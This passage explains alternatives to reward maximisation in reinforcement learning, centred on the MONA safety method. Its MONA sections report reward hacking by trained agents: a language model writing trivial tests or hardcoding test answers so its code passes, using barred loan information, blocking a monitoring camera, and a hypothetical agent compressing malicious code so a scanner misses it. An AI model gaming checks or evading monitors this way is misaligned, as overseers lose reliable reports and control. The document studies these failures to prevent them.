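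For example, suppose waiting in S leads to M only 20% of the time and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.54, so the agent should take the reward of 1. If it has tried waiting only twice, there is a 36% chance that it reached M at least once. It would then estimate the probability of reaching M as 50% or more, value waiting at 1.35 or more, and wrongly wait. An agent that plans with $\gamma = 0.5$ makes this mistake only if both tries reached M, which has a 4% chance.

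However, if waiting really leads to M 80% of the time, the agent that plans with $\gamma = 0.5$ wrongly takes the reward of 1 in 36% of cases, while the other agent does so in only 4%. A shorter horizon helps when apparent later gains are often flukes, but it also makes the agent miss real ones.

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit as protection against overfitting. If the states, actions and rewards are fixed but the transition probabilities can vary, only one policy can be optimal at $\gamma = 0$ (unless rewards are tied), because transitions don't matter. Raising $\gamma$ never removes a policy from the set that could be optimal, and usually adds more. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Having more candidates makes it more likely that one looks best only because of estimation errors.

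They also prove a bound on the resulting loss. Let $\gamma_e$ be the discount factor that measures success, $\gamma$ the one used for planning, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward and $n$ the number of samples of each action in each state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_e - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_e)(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}},$$

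where $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the cost of ignoring later rewards, and it disappears when $\gamma = \gamma_e$. The second is the cost of errors in the estimate, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data. The bound is too loose for choosing a discount factor in practice. With $\gamma_e = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first term alone is $90R_{\max}$, and no policy's value can exceed $100R_{\max}$.

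Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and measured success with a discount factor of $\gamma_e = 0.99$. The agent learned from 5 to 50 sequences of ten random actions. On average, the best planning discount factor was well below 0.99 and rose with the amount of data. Choosing it by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from the estimate, came close to the best fixed choice at every sample size.

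A short horizon also helped when the agent had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations before each move. The agent earned the most reward when it planned to an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Later work found similar patterns. In *POMRL* (2022), both more data and better prior knowledge of the environment lengthened the best horizon. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how far ahead an agent planned with a learned model on four control tasks, and the best horizon on each was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the return on three of the tasks was 9% to 86% lower than at the default horizon, because errors in the model's predictions build up with each step.

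*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that simpler policies and more random actions gave the same kind of trade-off as a lower discount factor, so a designer can try to prevent overfitting without making the agent short-sighted. The designer could also vary the discount factor between states. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) points out that a few states can make a very high discount factor necessary for the whole problem. In the original toy problem, the agent needs a discount factor above 1/3 to choose correctly in S, but in M it chooses correctly even at 0.

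## Can an overseer's judgement replace future rewards?

An overseer, which may be a person or another program, could give a myopic agent foresight by rewarding each action for how useful it looks for the future. This could help because rewards outside simple games usually have loopholes, and an agent trained to maximise return tends to exploit them, a problem known as reward hacking. If the task's own rewards measured exactly what the designer wanted, the overseer would be unnecessary, because an agent that maximised its return would find good strategies by itself.

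Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of reward hacking in *MONA*. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot agrees with its user instead of telling the truth. In multi-step reward hacking, the high return depends on at least two steps that wouldn't earn it separately. An overseer is more likely to miss the multi-step form, because there are far more sequences of actions than single actions, and an early step can corrupt the evaluation of a later one.

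Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), aims to remove the incentive for multi-step reward hacking even when nobody can recognise the hacking. The blog post *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* discusses an earlier version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, who credited it mainly to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

### Short-sighted training, far-sighted rewards

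MONA replaces the discounted future value in the ordinary objective with a judgement, so the agent learns to pick the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the environment. The approval reward, $r^A$, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects, made before anyone sees what the action leads to.

A myopic agent in the toy problem takes the reward of 1, but it waits if the overseer adds an approval reward of more than 1 for waiting and none for taking. An overseer that expects the agent to finish in M might set the approval for waiting at 2.7, but 1.1 would also make it wait, and the overseer doesn't need to add approval for finishing in M.

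To train a neural network with MONA, a developer splits each episode into one-step episodes, adds the overseer's approval to each reward and applies an ordinary policy-gradient update. A myopic agent can't correct a mistaken approval from experience, just as it can't correct a mistaken shaping potential.

Rewarding each step isn't enough to make training myopic. David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, told Filan (2025) that "process supervision" used to often mean the same thing as MONA, but now usually means rewarding individual steps while still maximising the sum of those rewards. Training a chatbot on human ratings of single responses, by contrast, is already close to MONA, so MONA matters most for agents that act over many steps.

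Suppose the approval for each action is the discounted value of the next state under some expert's policy. The immediate reward plus the approval is then the expert's action-value, and a MONA agent picks the action with the highest one. By the policy improvement theorem, the agent's expected return is at least as high as the expert's from every state. The table applies this to an expert who chooses at random in S.

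| How often the expert finishes in M | Approval for waiting | Expert's return | MONA agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 | 1.85 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 1.175 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.905 | 1 |

In the second row, the agent does much better than the expert whose judgement it learned from. In the third, the expert does so badly in M that waiting looks worse than taking the 1. The agent would have finished in M every time, but it never learns that going there is worthwhile.

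### What does the agent have an incentive to control?

Farquhar and colleagues state their main safety claim as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how actions, states and rewards affect one another. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something that counts towards its objective.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's objective includes every later reward. Its present action can affect each of these rewards through the later states, so it has an incentive to control all of those states and rewards. Under MONA, the objective includes only the reward and approval for the present action. The agent has an incentive to control these two and the state that its action directly affects, but no later state or reward.

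The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from which rewards the objective includes. The result applies only to the training objective, so a trained model may still plan ahead for other reasons. The objective removes the agent's incentive to use the current step to prepare a deception that earns reward later, but the agent still has an incentive to mislead its overseer about the current action, for instance by making a bad plan sound good.

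### Writing tests, then code

The first two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same rewards. The two methods differed only in whether the reward for the second step affected the update to the first.

In the coding task, the model read a simple programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. A separate language model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but it wasn't instructed to consider how well the tests covered the problem. The first model then wrote the solution. Its reward for this step was the share of its own tests that the solution passed, minus a small length penalty. This reward had ten times the weight of the rating. The task represents work that a developer can't fully evaluate without the agent's help.

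After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For example, when the problem was to sort a list, each test used a list already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged. Such code received a high reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held out of training. The model trained with MONA received a lower measured reward but did much better on the held-out tests.

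The same rewards can lead to opposite results. Suppose, for example, that the rater gives thorough tests a score of 1 and trivial ones 0.8, and that the model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones.

| Tests | Weighted rating | Code reward | What ordinary training counts for the tests | What MONA counts for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
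| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Filan objected that trivial tests can be perfectly correct. If the rater gave trivial and thorough tests the same score of 1, each would count for 0.10 under MONA, and training would not favour the thorough ones. Lindner replied that the rater probably favoured more comprehensive tests despite its instructions. He added that with equal scores, training would at least not push the model away from its initial tendency to write reasonable tests. The researchers didn't run the experiment with a rater that scored correctness alone.

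This limits how general the result is. Either the overseer must rate the preparation for a hack slightly lower than honest work, even if it doesn't recognise the hack, or the model must start with good habits. Lindner expects most preparations for a hack to look odd to a human overseer, which is plausible for trivial tests but harder to judge for strategies nobody has seen yet.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The rules barred the model from using one piece of information that would have raised the measured reward. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used it anyway, while one trained with MONA did not and scored about as well as the rules allowed.

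### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, tested longer sequences of actions. An agent moves around a small grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera that points at the hole. It earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The designers want it to push in one box, at which point the camera detects the box and ends the episode. But the agent can also block the camera with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first as well.

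To simulate an overseer, Farquhar and colleagues found the best policy for a corrected reward, which gives −1 for a second box. They used this policy's value function as the overseer's approval.

Suppose the intended solution takes six more steps and the hack takes 15. The returns are 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so an ordinary agent learns the hack. A MONA agent compares only the approval for each possible next step. A step towards the intended solution leaves five more to go, so its approval is 0.95. If the first step of the hack leads away from the intended solution and leaves seven to go, its approval is 0.93. The agent therefore steps towards the intended solution, even though the overseer has no rule against blocking cameras.

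An agent trained with MONA learned the intended behaviour, while an agent that optimised over a long horizon learned to block the camera. The researchers also tried intermediate settings, in which the agent counted rewards for a fixed number of steps and then added the approval. Unlike a discount factor, this cutoff gives later rewards no weight. Agents blocked the camera more often when the horizon was longer.

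When the researchers added noise to the approval, the one-step agent performed the intended behaviour less reliably. This is expected if the approvals for good and bad steps differ by as little as 0.02. A somewhat longer horizon restored good performance without bringing back the hack, even with a lot of noise. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

The hack took more steps when the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, which made longer horizons safer. But a developer who doesn't know what the hack is can't know how many steps it takes, and would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

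MONA can remove a hack that the agent has already learned. The researchers started from a policy that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA, using PPO. The agent unlearned the hack about as quickly as an agent trained from scratch learned the intended behaviour. MONA therefore changes what training reinforces, and its success doesn't depend on the approval leading the agent away from the camera before it discovers the hack.

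The approval in this experiment came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. The experiment therefore shows that a myopic agent can follow good approval, but not that a real overseer could provide it.

### When the approval depends on outcomes

The theorem assumes that later events don't affect the approval. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption in the loan task. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. This created a path in the causal diagram from the summary through the later decision to the approval. The agent had no incentive to help its own later decisions, but it quickly learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen model's decisions, and the excluded information again affected who got a loan.

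An overseer can bring the problem back without running anything, by predicting the measured reward too well. If the approval is the exact optimal value of the next state, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the measured reward. In Camera Dropbox, that policy blocks the camera. The same would happen gradually if a developer kept updating the approval to match the improved agent's value function, since repeated policy improvement leads to the best policy for the measured reward. A safe overseer has to judge whether the events it foresees are good, and not only how much reward they will bring.

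Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| It predicts how it would finish the task itself | It rejects plans that it couldn't carry out |
| It predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | It rejects plans whose benefits it can't see |
| It relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
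| It finishes the task itself, in a simulator or for real | The agent can steer it into completing a hack |
| It lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| It lets the agent finish for real and uses the result | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than inventing it or carrying it out.

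Filan argues that an overseer with a moderate amount of foresight may be the most dangerous. If it doesn't foresee that a hack will produce an attractive result, it has no reason to approve the first step. If it foresees the result and understands how the hack produces it, it will disapprove. But if it correctly predicts the result without recognising the bad means, it may approve. For instance, an overseer might approve a new corporate structure because it expects profits, without seeing that they depend on something it would reject.

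Lindner thinks a person who imagines an action's consequences is unlikely to predict the result without understanding how it would come about, though he accepts that a prediction market could do so. Filan's example is a reason to doubt that better forecasting always makes MONA safer. More accurate predictions help only if the overseer also understands what would lead to the predicted result.

### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

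In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, an independent preprint from March, Heath (2026) examined what happens when the approval comes from a trained model. The overseer consisted of two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

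| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from result files that the MONA researchers had released, not from new training runs. They confirm what the original experiment found but don't replicate it independently. (Heath did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which uses a table instead of a neural network.)

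The last row comes from a single run with 1,536 steps of PPO, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The agent usually failed to push even one box into the hole, so it rarely had the chance to cheat by pushing in two. With more training, it might have learned the intended behaviour or the hack, as Heath acknowledges. The 11.9% therefore doesn't show how much performance is lost by using a learned overseer.

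The overseer also needed to learn from examples of the hack. MONA is supposed to help when nobody can recognise the hack, and then a developer couldn't label such examples. A fairer test would train the overseer only on people's judgements of which actions look useful.

### What MONA gives up

The main drawback is that the agent doesn't learn good strategies whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible to learn "Move 37" with MONA. The program AlphaGo played this move in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It looked like a mistake at first but turned out to be brilliant.

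Filan considers this move a poor example. Lee thought about it for a long time, and commentators found it unusual but didn't dismiss it, so strong players might have given it some approval. Some opening moves that Go programs discovered later are better examples, because their point becomes clear only about ten moves on. Filan suggests an experiment in which a Go program gets its approval from the value function of a strong amateur. The result would show how far an agent can surpass its overseer, which the policy improvement theorem doesn't quantify.

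MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding task, a model occasionally wrote varied, correct tests and then wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The researchers relied on the penalty for long code to discourage this. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to notice and fix, but concede that this is a pragmatic argument.

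The answer also depends on how long each step is. A longer step gives the agent more room to find good strategies, but also more room to deceive the overseer before the next evaluation. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent can't cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. For a research agent, the overseer might evaluate its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. It may be hard to tell which steps are short enough for very capable agents.

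Even with short steps, MONA offers no guarantee against multi-step hacks. The first step of a hack might earn approval for an unrelated reason, and once the agent has taken it, the rest may need no planning. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

### Is the trade worth making?

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward, and the harm from missed cases was limited. The researchers expect the case for MONA to strengthen once agents use strategies that people can't evaluate, especially if a single undetected hack could be catastrophic.

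They make an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't fully trust the monitor. Suppose an agent trained to make money starts sending out malicious code, and a scanner catches it. If the developer penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm but still trains it on its profits, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, even from an overseer that had never thought of it.

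Critics doubt that the method is practical for developers. Filan is sceptical that it works well in general, and notes that an agent with an unusual but excellent business plan would do worse if its overseer distrusted the plan. Collecting approval is also expensive, and Lindner agrees that the expense probably outweighs any savings from the simpler update. A MONA agent will usually earn a lower measured reward than an ordinary one, because only the ordinary agent is trained to maximise total reward. A developer with competitors would see this loss immediately, but would see the benefit only in evaluations that the agent can't influence.

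Lindner replies that an agent doesn't need to match the best possible performance to be useful. He often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of, so an agent trained on such judgements could become a better researcher than its overseers. This is a reasonable argument for some kinds of work, but the experiments don't test it. All three used tasks designed to produce reward hacking, and in such tasks MONA can improve the true result while lowering the measured one. On a task with an accurate reward, MONA could at best match ordinary training, provided ordinary training finds the best policy.

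The researchers had hoped to test MONA in more realistic settings, but the language-model agents they started with explored too few sensible strategies for any multi-step reinforcement learning to work well. Lindner said in 2025 that such tests had become much easier, and that he most wanted someone to build the best possible agent for a real task and then compare different kinds of approval on it.

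## Can an agent learn from returns without maximising them?

An agent can learn from returns without being trained to increase them. In return-conditioned learning, a model learns from recorded episodes to predict which action the agent took, given the state and the return that followed. The user then specifies a high return, and the agent takes the actions the model predicts. Training is ordinary supervised learning, with no value function or policy gradient.

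### Turning returns into requests

Schmidhuber (2019) proposed this approach in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*. An upside-down agent receives a desired reward and a time limit as inputs, rather than predicting rewards, and learns to treat these inputs as a command, such as "get lots of reward within at most so much time".

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied a similar idea to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Their Decision Transformer uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, to predict the next action from the desired return and the past states and actions. It matched or beat the best model-free offline methods of the time on Atari games and simulated robots. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a much smaller network without a transformer does about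 as well on most simulated running and walking tasks, so giving the network the desired return seems to matter more than using a transformer.

Let $g_t$ be the return from step $t$, usually without discounting. The model minimises

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{\text{episodes}} \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g_t).$$

This is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions, and it rewards accurate predictions for bad episodes as much as for good ones. Expected return does not appear in it. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the result is

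$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \mu(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)},$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that produced the data. The model makes an action more likely if the requested return followed it unusually often.

Suppose the model is trained on data from the random policy in the toy problem. If the user requests a return of 3, the model waits and then finishes. If the user requests 1, it takes the reward of 1, and if the user requests 0, it waits and then quits. The aim therefore comes from the user's request, not from training. No episode in the data has a return of 2, so the model's response to a request for 2 depends on how the network extrapolates.

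Requesting a higher return than any in the data is also risky. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance can track the requested return up to about the highest recorded return and then drop sharply.

### When a high return was luck

Suppose an agent has two options. "Gamble" gives a return of 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, while "safe" always gives a return of 3. The recorded agent chose each option half the time.

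| Requested return | What the model does | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gambles | 2 |
| 3 | Plays safe | 3 |
| 0 | Gambles | 2 |

Every recorded return of 10 followed a gamble, so a request for 10 makes the model gamble every time. It also gambles every time when asked for 0. More data doesn't help, because the model has correctly learned which action goes with a return of 10, but not how often that action fails.

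Asking for 3 solves the problem here, but *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows that sometimes no request works. In one version of its example, a good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, and otherwise the return is 0. The recorded agent chose the good action only 10% of the time. Good and bad actions therefore produced a return of 1 equally often (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so a model asked for 1 chooses each half the time. Its average return is 0.5, although always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Asking for 0 does even worse.

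Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return-conditioned learning comes close to the requested return under three conditions:

- The data contain the requested return often enough, with probability at least $\alpha$ from every starting state.
- The environment is nearly deterministic, so that each step departs from its usual outcome with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- The request falls by the amount of each reward the agent receives.

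If an episode has $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound is 1.2 for an episode of 10 steps, where the highest possible return is 10. For 100 steps it is 120, which is more than the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. In a fully deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is 0 and requesting the best possible return gives an optimal policy, as long as that return occurs in the data. The user also has to know the best possible return, whereas Q-learning estimates it.

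The effect of randomness therefore depends on the data. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the good action gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and the bad one with probability 0.01, while the recorded agent behaved as before. A model asked for a reward of 1 would choose the good action 92% of the time. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) analyses agents that repeatedly collect new episodes and learn from them. It proves a form of continuity at deterministic environments, so sufficiently small amounts of randomness change the resulting policies and values only slightly.

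### Conditioning on what the agent controls

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a general test for whether a model can reliably achieve a goal. Selecting the episodes that reached the goal must not change how the environment appears to behave. A return of 10 fails this test if it depends on a gamble that pays off 20% of the time, because the gamble always pays off in the selected episodes.

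A method called ESPER replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. One network sorts episodes into clusters, and another tries to predict the environment's next state from the current state, the action and the cluster. Training adjusts the clusters so that they help predict the agent's actions but don't help predict the next state. A cluster should therefore reflect what the agent did, not how lucky it was. In the two-option example, ESPER would ideally put all gambles in one cluster with an average return of 2 and all safe choices in another with an average of 3. The highest return available to request would then be 3, and the model would choose the safe option.

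Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks with random outcomes. In the gambling task, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two gambles lose on average. In Connect Four, the opponent has a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the agent gets a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The highest possible average return is 1 in each task, and the table shows the best result for each method.

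| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the Decision Transformer is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper reports an average return of no more than 0.2 for it. In the game 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million steps of data than with 5% of them, which we would expect if luck were the problem. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method with a value function, also solved the gambling task. ESPER's advantage in the other two tasks depends on a good model of the environment and on adversarial training, which is sensitive to its settings.

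### What does imitating success optimise?

Developers often train language models in a similar way, by selecting successful answers and fine-tuning the model to imitate them. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that if every episode either succeeds or fails, exactly imitating the successful ones maximises the improvement in success rate, to a first approximation, within a limit on how far the policy may change. The data determine this limit, which leaves little room to make rare actions common.

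For a single decision, let $Q(a)$ be the probability of success after action $a$. The relative improvement in the success rate is then

$$\frac{\text{new rate} - \text{old rate}}{\text{old rate}} = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q}{\text{mean of } Q}\right)^2,$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the old policy's choices. The right-hand side can't be negative, so exact imitation never lowers the success rate. It may hardly raise it, though. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the old policy chose them equally often, imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better action would give 50.5%.

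The guarantee covers only the chosen definition of success. In the gamble, suppose success means a return of 10. The two success probabilities are 0.2 and 0, so the ratio above is 1 and the success rate doubles, from 10% to 20%. But the average return falls from 2.5 to 2. This illustrates Russo's warning that setting a threshold on returns can speed up improvement but move the agent away from the true objective.

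### Joining the good parts of different episodes

Return-conditioned learning can fail even without luck. Suppose the toy problem's data come from two agents. One always starts in S, takes or waits with equal probability, and always quits if it reaches M. The other always starts in M and finishes. Together, their episodes contain every step needed to earn 3 from S, but no episode that starts in S earns 3.

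The highest recorded return from S is 1, so a model asked for a return of 1 gets it, but a model asked for 3 has no example to follow. Q-learning avoids this problem because it learns from the second agent that finishing is worth 3, and bootstrapping then gives waiting a value of 2.7. Researchers call this joining of episodes "stitching", and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the inability to do it as the central limitation of Decision Transformers.

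Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether return-conditioned methods can combine parts of different episodes, using a point that moves around a walled area towards a goal. Some recorded episodes led from the start to the top of the area, and others led from the left side to the goal. A small return-conditioned network did almost as well as the value-based methods, but only because it copied the most common action until it reached a place where the data showed the way to the goal. When the researchers added episodes that went from the start in another direction, the network failed. The Decision Transformer failed even without these extra episodes, because it takes the whole history into account and no recorded episode with that beginning had gone on to the goal.

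A good return may also be too rare to appear in the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a deterministic problem with four states and episodes of $H$ steps, in which only requesting a return above $H/2$ makes the better first action more likely. The recorded agent achieves such a return in at most one of $10^{H/2}$ episodes, or one in ten billion when an episode has 20 steps. A value-based method needs examples of the individual steps but doesn't need an example of a whole successful episode.

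Value-based methods did better than return-conditioned ones on most of the standard datasets tested. The gap was largest in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and the recorded behaviour is erratic. The return-conditioned Decision Transformer did best on 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, where the data were good but scarce. With 5,000 expert episodes of the same task, the value-based methods caught up. Return-conditioned learning is therefore a reasonable choice when the data already contain good episodes and the environment is predictable. It also avoids the instability of bootstrapping with neural networks.

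### Recent repairs

Many recent fixes reintroduce a value function. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested several versions of the Decision Transformer and found large gaps between the requested and the actual return. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, changing the request had almost no effect. Some earlier fixes trained the model to choose actions with high estimated values, but this pushed it towards high returns whatever the user requested.

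Their method, Q-Align DT, also trains a critic, but uses it mainly to put the model's actions in the right order. During training, it changes the requested return by a random amount $\delta$ and compares the model's new action $a^\delta$ with its old action $a$. It applies a penalty whenever the condition

$$\text{sign}(\delta)\,\big[Q(s,a^\delta) - Q(s,a)\big] \ge 0$$

fails, so a higher request should never lead to an action with a lower estimated value. In the gambling example, the critic values gambling at 2 and playing safe at 3. A model that plays safe when asked for 3 but gambles when asked for 10 would therefore incur the penalty. The ordinary training loss still favours gambling at 10, so the outcome depends on the weight of the penalty.

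Yang and Zhang report better control over the return and competitive performance across standard offline tasks. They also prove that, if the critic is fixed and the data cover every action, the model picks the action with the highest estimated value when the requested return is extremely high. At that extreme, the method maximises again and depends on the critic's accuracy.

*QHyer* (2026) conditions the model on an estimated action-value instead of the recorded return, and estimates this value without bootstrapping. In a single illustrative example from a medium-sized AntMaze, its agent joined segments from several recorded policies and reached the goal, while another Decision Transformer variant stopped halfway.

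Games against an opponent pose another problem, because a high return may only mean that the opponent played badly. An earlier method conditions on the worst-case return instead, but *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that that method estimates this return accurately only when the game itself involves no chance.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

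Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) give up maximisation in a different way. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) introduced them for problems such as drug discovery, where a laboratory can test a large batch of candidates at once and wants them to be varied. A GFlowNet learns to produce each finished object $x$ with probability

$$P(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} R(x'),$$

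where $R(x)$ is its reward, which must not be negative.

Reward is modelled as a flow, like water, from the starting state to the finished objects. The flow into each state in between must equal the flow out of it, and the flow into a finished object must equal its reward. In the toy problem without discounting, the flow is 1 to taking and 3 through M to finishing. The agent therefore takes the 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise waits and finishes. Its average return is 2.5, compared with 3 for an agent that maximises.

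The flow through a state resembles a value, but it adds up the rewards the agent can reach from there. If the agent had two different ways to finish from M, each worth 3, the optimal value of M would still be 3, but the flow through M would double to 6 and the agent would wait six times out of seven.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea to language models in *FlowRL*. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with reward $r$, the target is

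$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. A small network learns to estimate $\log Z(x)$, and the method trains both networks to reduce

$$\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \beta r(x,y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]^2.$$

Suppose the original model solves a problem by one correct method 20% of the time and by another 5% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. With a high $\beta$, the target gives the two methods probabilities of about 80% and 20%. An agent that maximises only expected reward doesn't need to keep both, because always using either one also earns the highest reward.

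However, the exponential makes "in proportion to reward" a loose description. Zhu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 15, so a difference of 1 in reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 3.3 million. The target is also less of a break with maximisation than it looks. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, satisfies

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \log Z.$$

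Since $\log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, moving the policy towards the target is the same as maximising expected reward minus a penalty for differing from the original model. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the same point about reward maximisation with an entropy bonus. FlowRL's final loss divides the log-probabilities by the answer's length, which stabilises training but changes the exact target.

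Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on six mathematics benchmarks and several coding ones. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, all six mathematics benchmarks | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| 32B, all six mathematics benchmarks | 43.3% | 38.3% | 48.4% |
| 7B, AMC 2023 only | 63.4% | 64.5% | 54.5% |
| 32B, AMC 2023 only | 76.4% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
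| 7B, LiveCodeBench (coding) | 35.1% | 32.8% | 37.4% |

FlowRL had the best average but did worse on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems. Another language model rated its solutions almost twice as varied as PPO's. The higher average may come as much from the implementation as from the objective. Without its correction for answers from an older version of the policy, FlowRL's average for the smaller model fell to 26.7%, below both PPO and GRPO.

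*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that FlowRL can still settle on one kind of solution. FlowRL trains on answers sampled from the policy, so once the policy stops using a method, that method no longer appears in the training answers and can't get credit. The proposed remedy adds a term that directly compares the policy's distribution over its sampled answers with the target distribution.

### Maximising the highest single reward

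An agent can also keep maximising but replace the sum of rewards with the largest one:

$$\hat{G}_t = \max\{r_t,\ \gamma r_{t+1},\ \gamma^2 r_{t+2},\ \dots\}.$$

*Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates the difference with a small grid. An ordinary Q-learning agent moves along the bottom row, where the rewards add up to 27.5. An agent that maximises the highest single reward takes the top row, where one cell gives a reward of 9, even though the row's total is 26.8.

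This objective suits tasks where the agent only has to reach a goal, because the designer can reward progress without giving the agent a reason to stop on the way. In the earlier example, a bonus of 1 for every arrival in M made stalling there forever worth 10, more than the 3 for finishing. Under the new objective, stalling is worth 1, so the agent finishes. The objective suits other tasks badly, such as collecting soda cans, where the robot that earns 1 for each can would gain nothing from a second.

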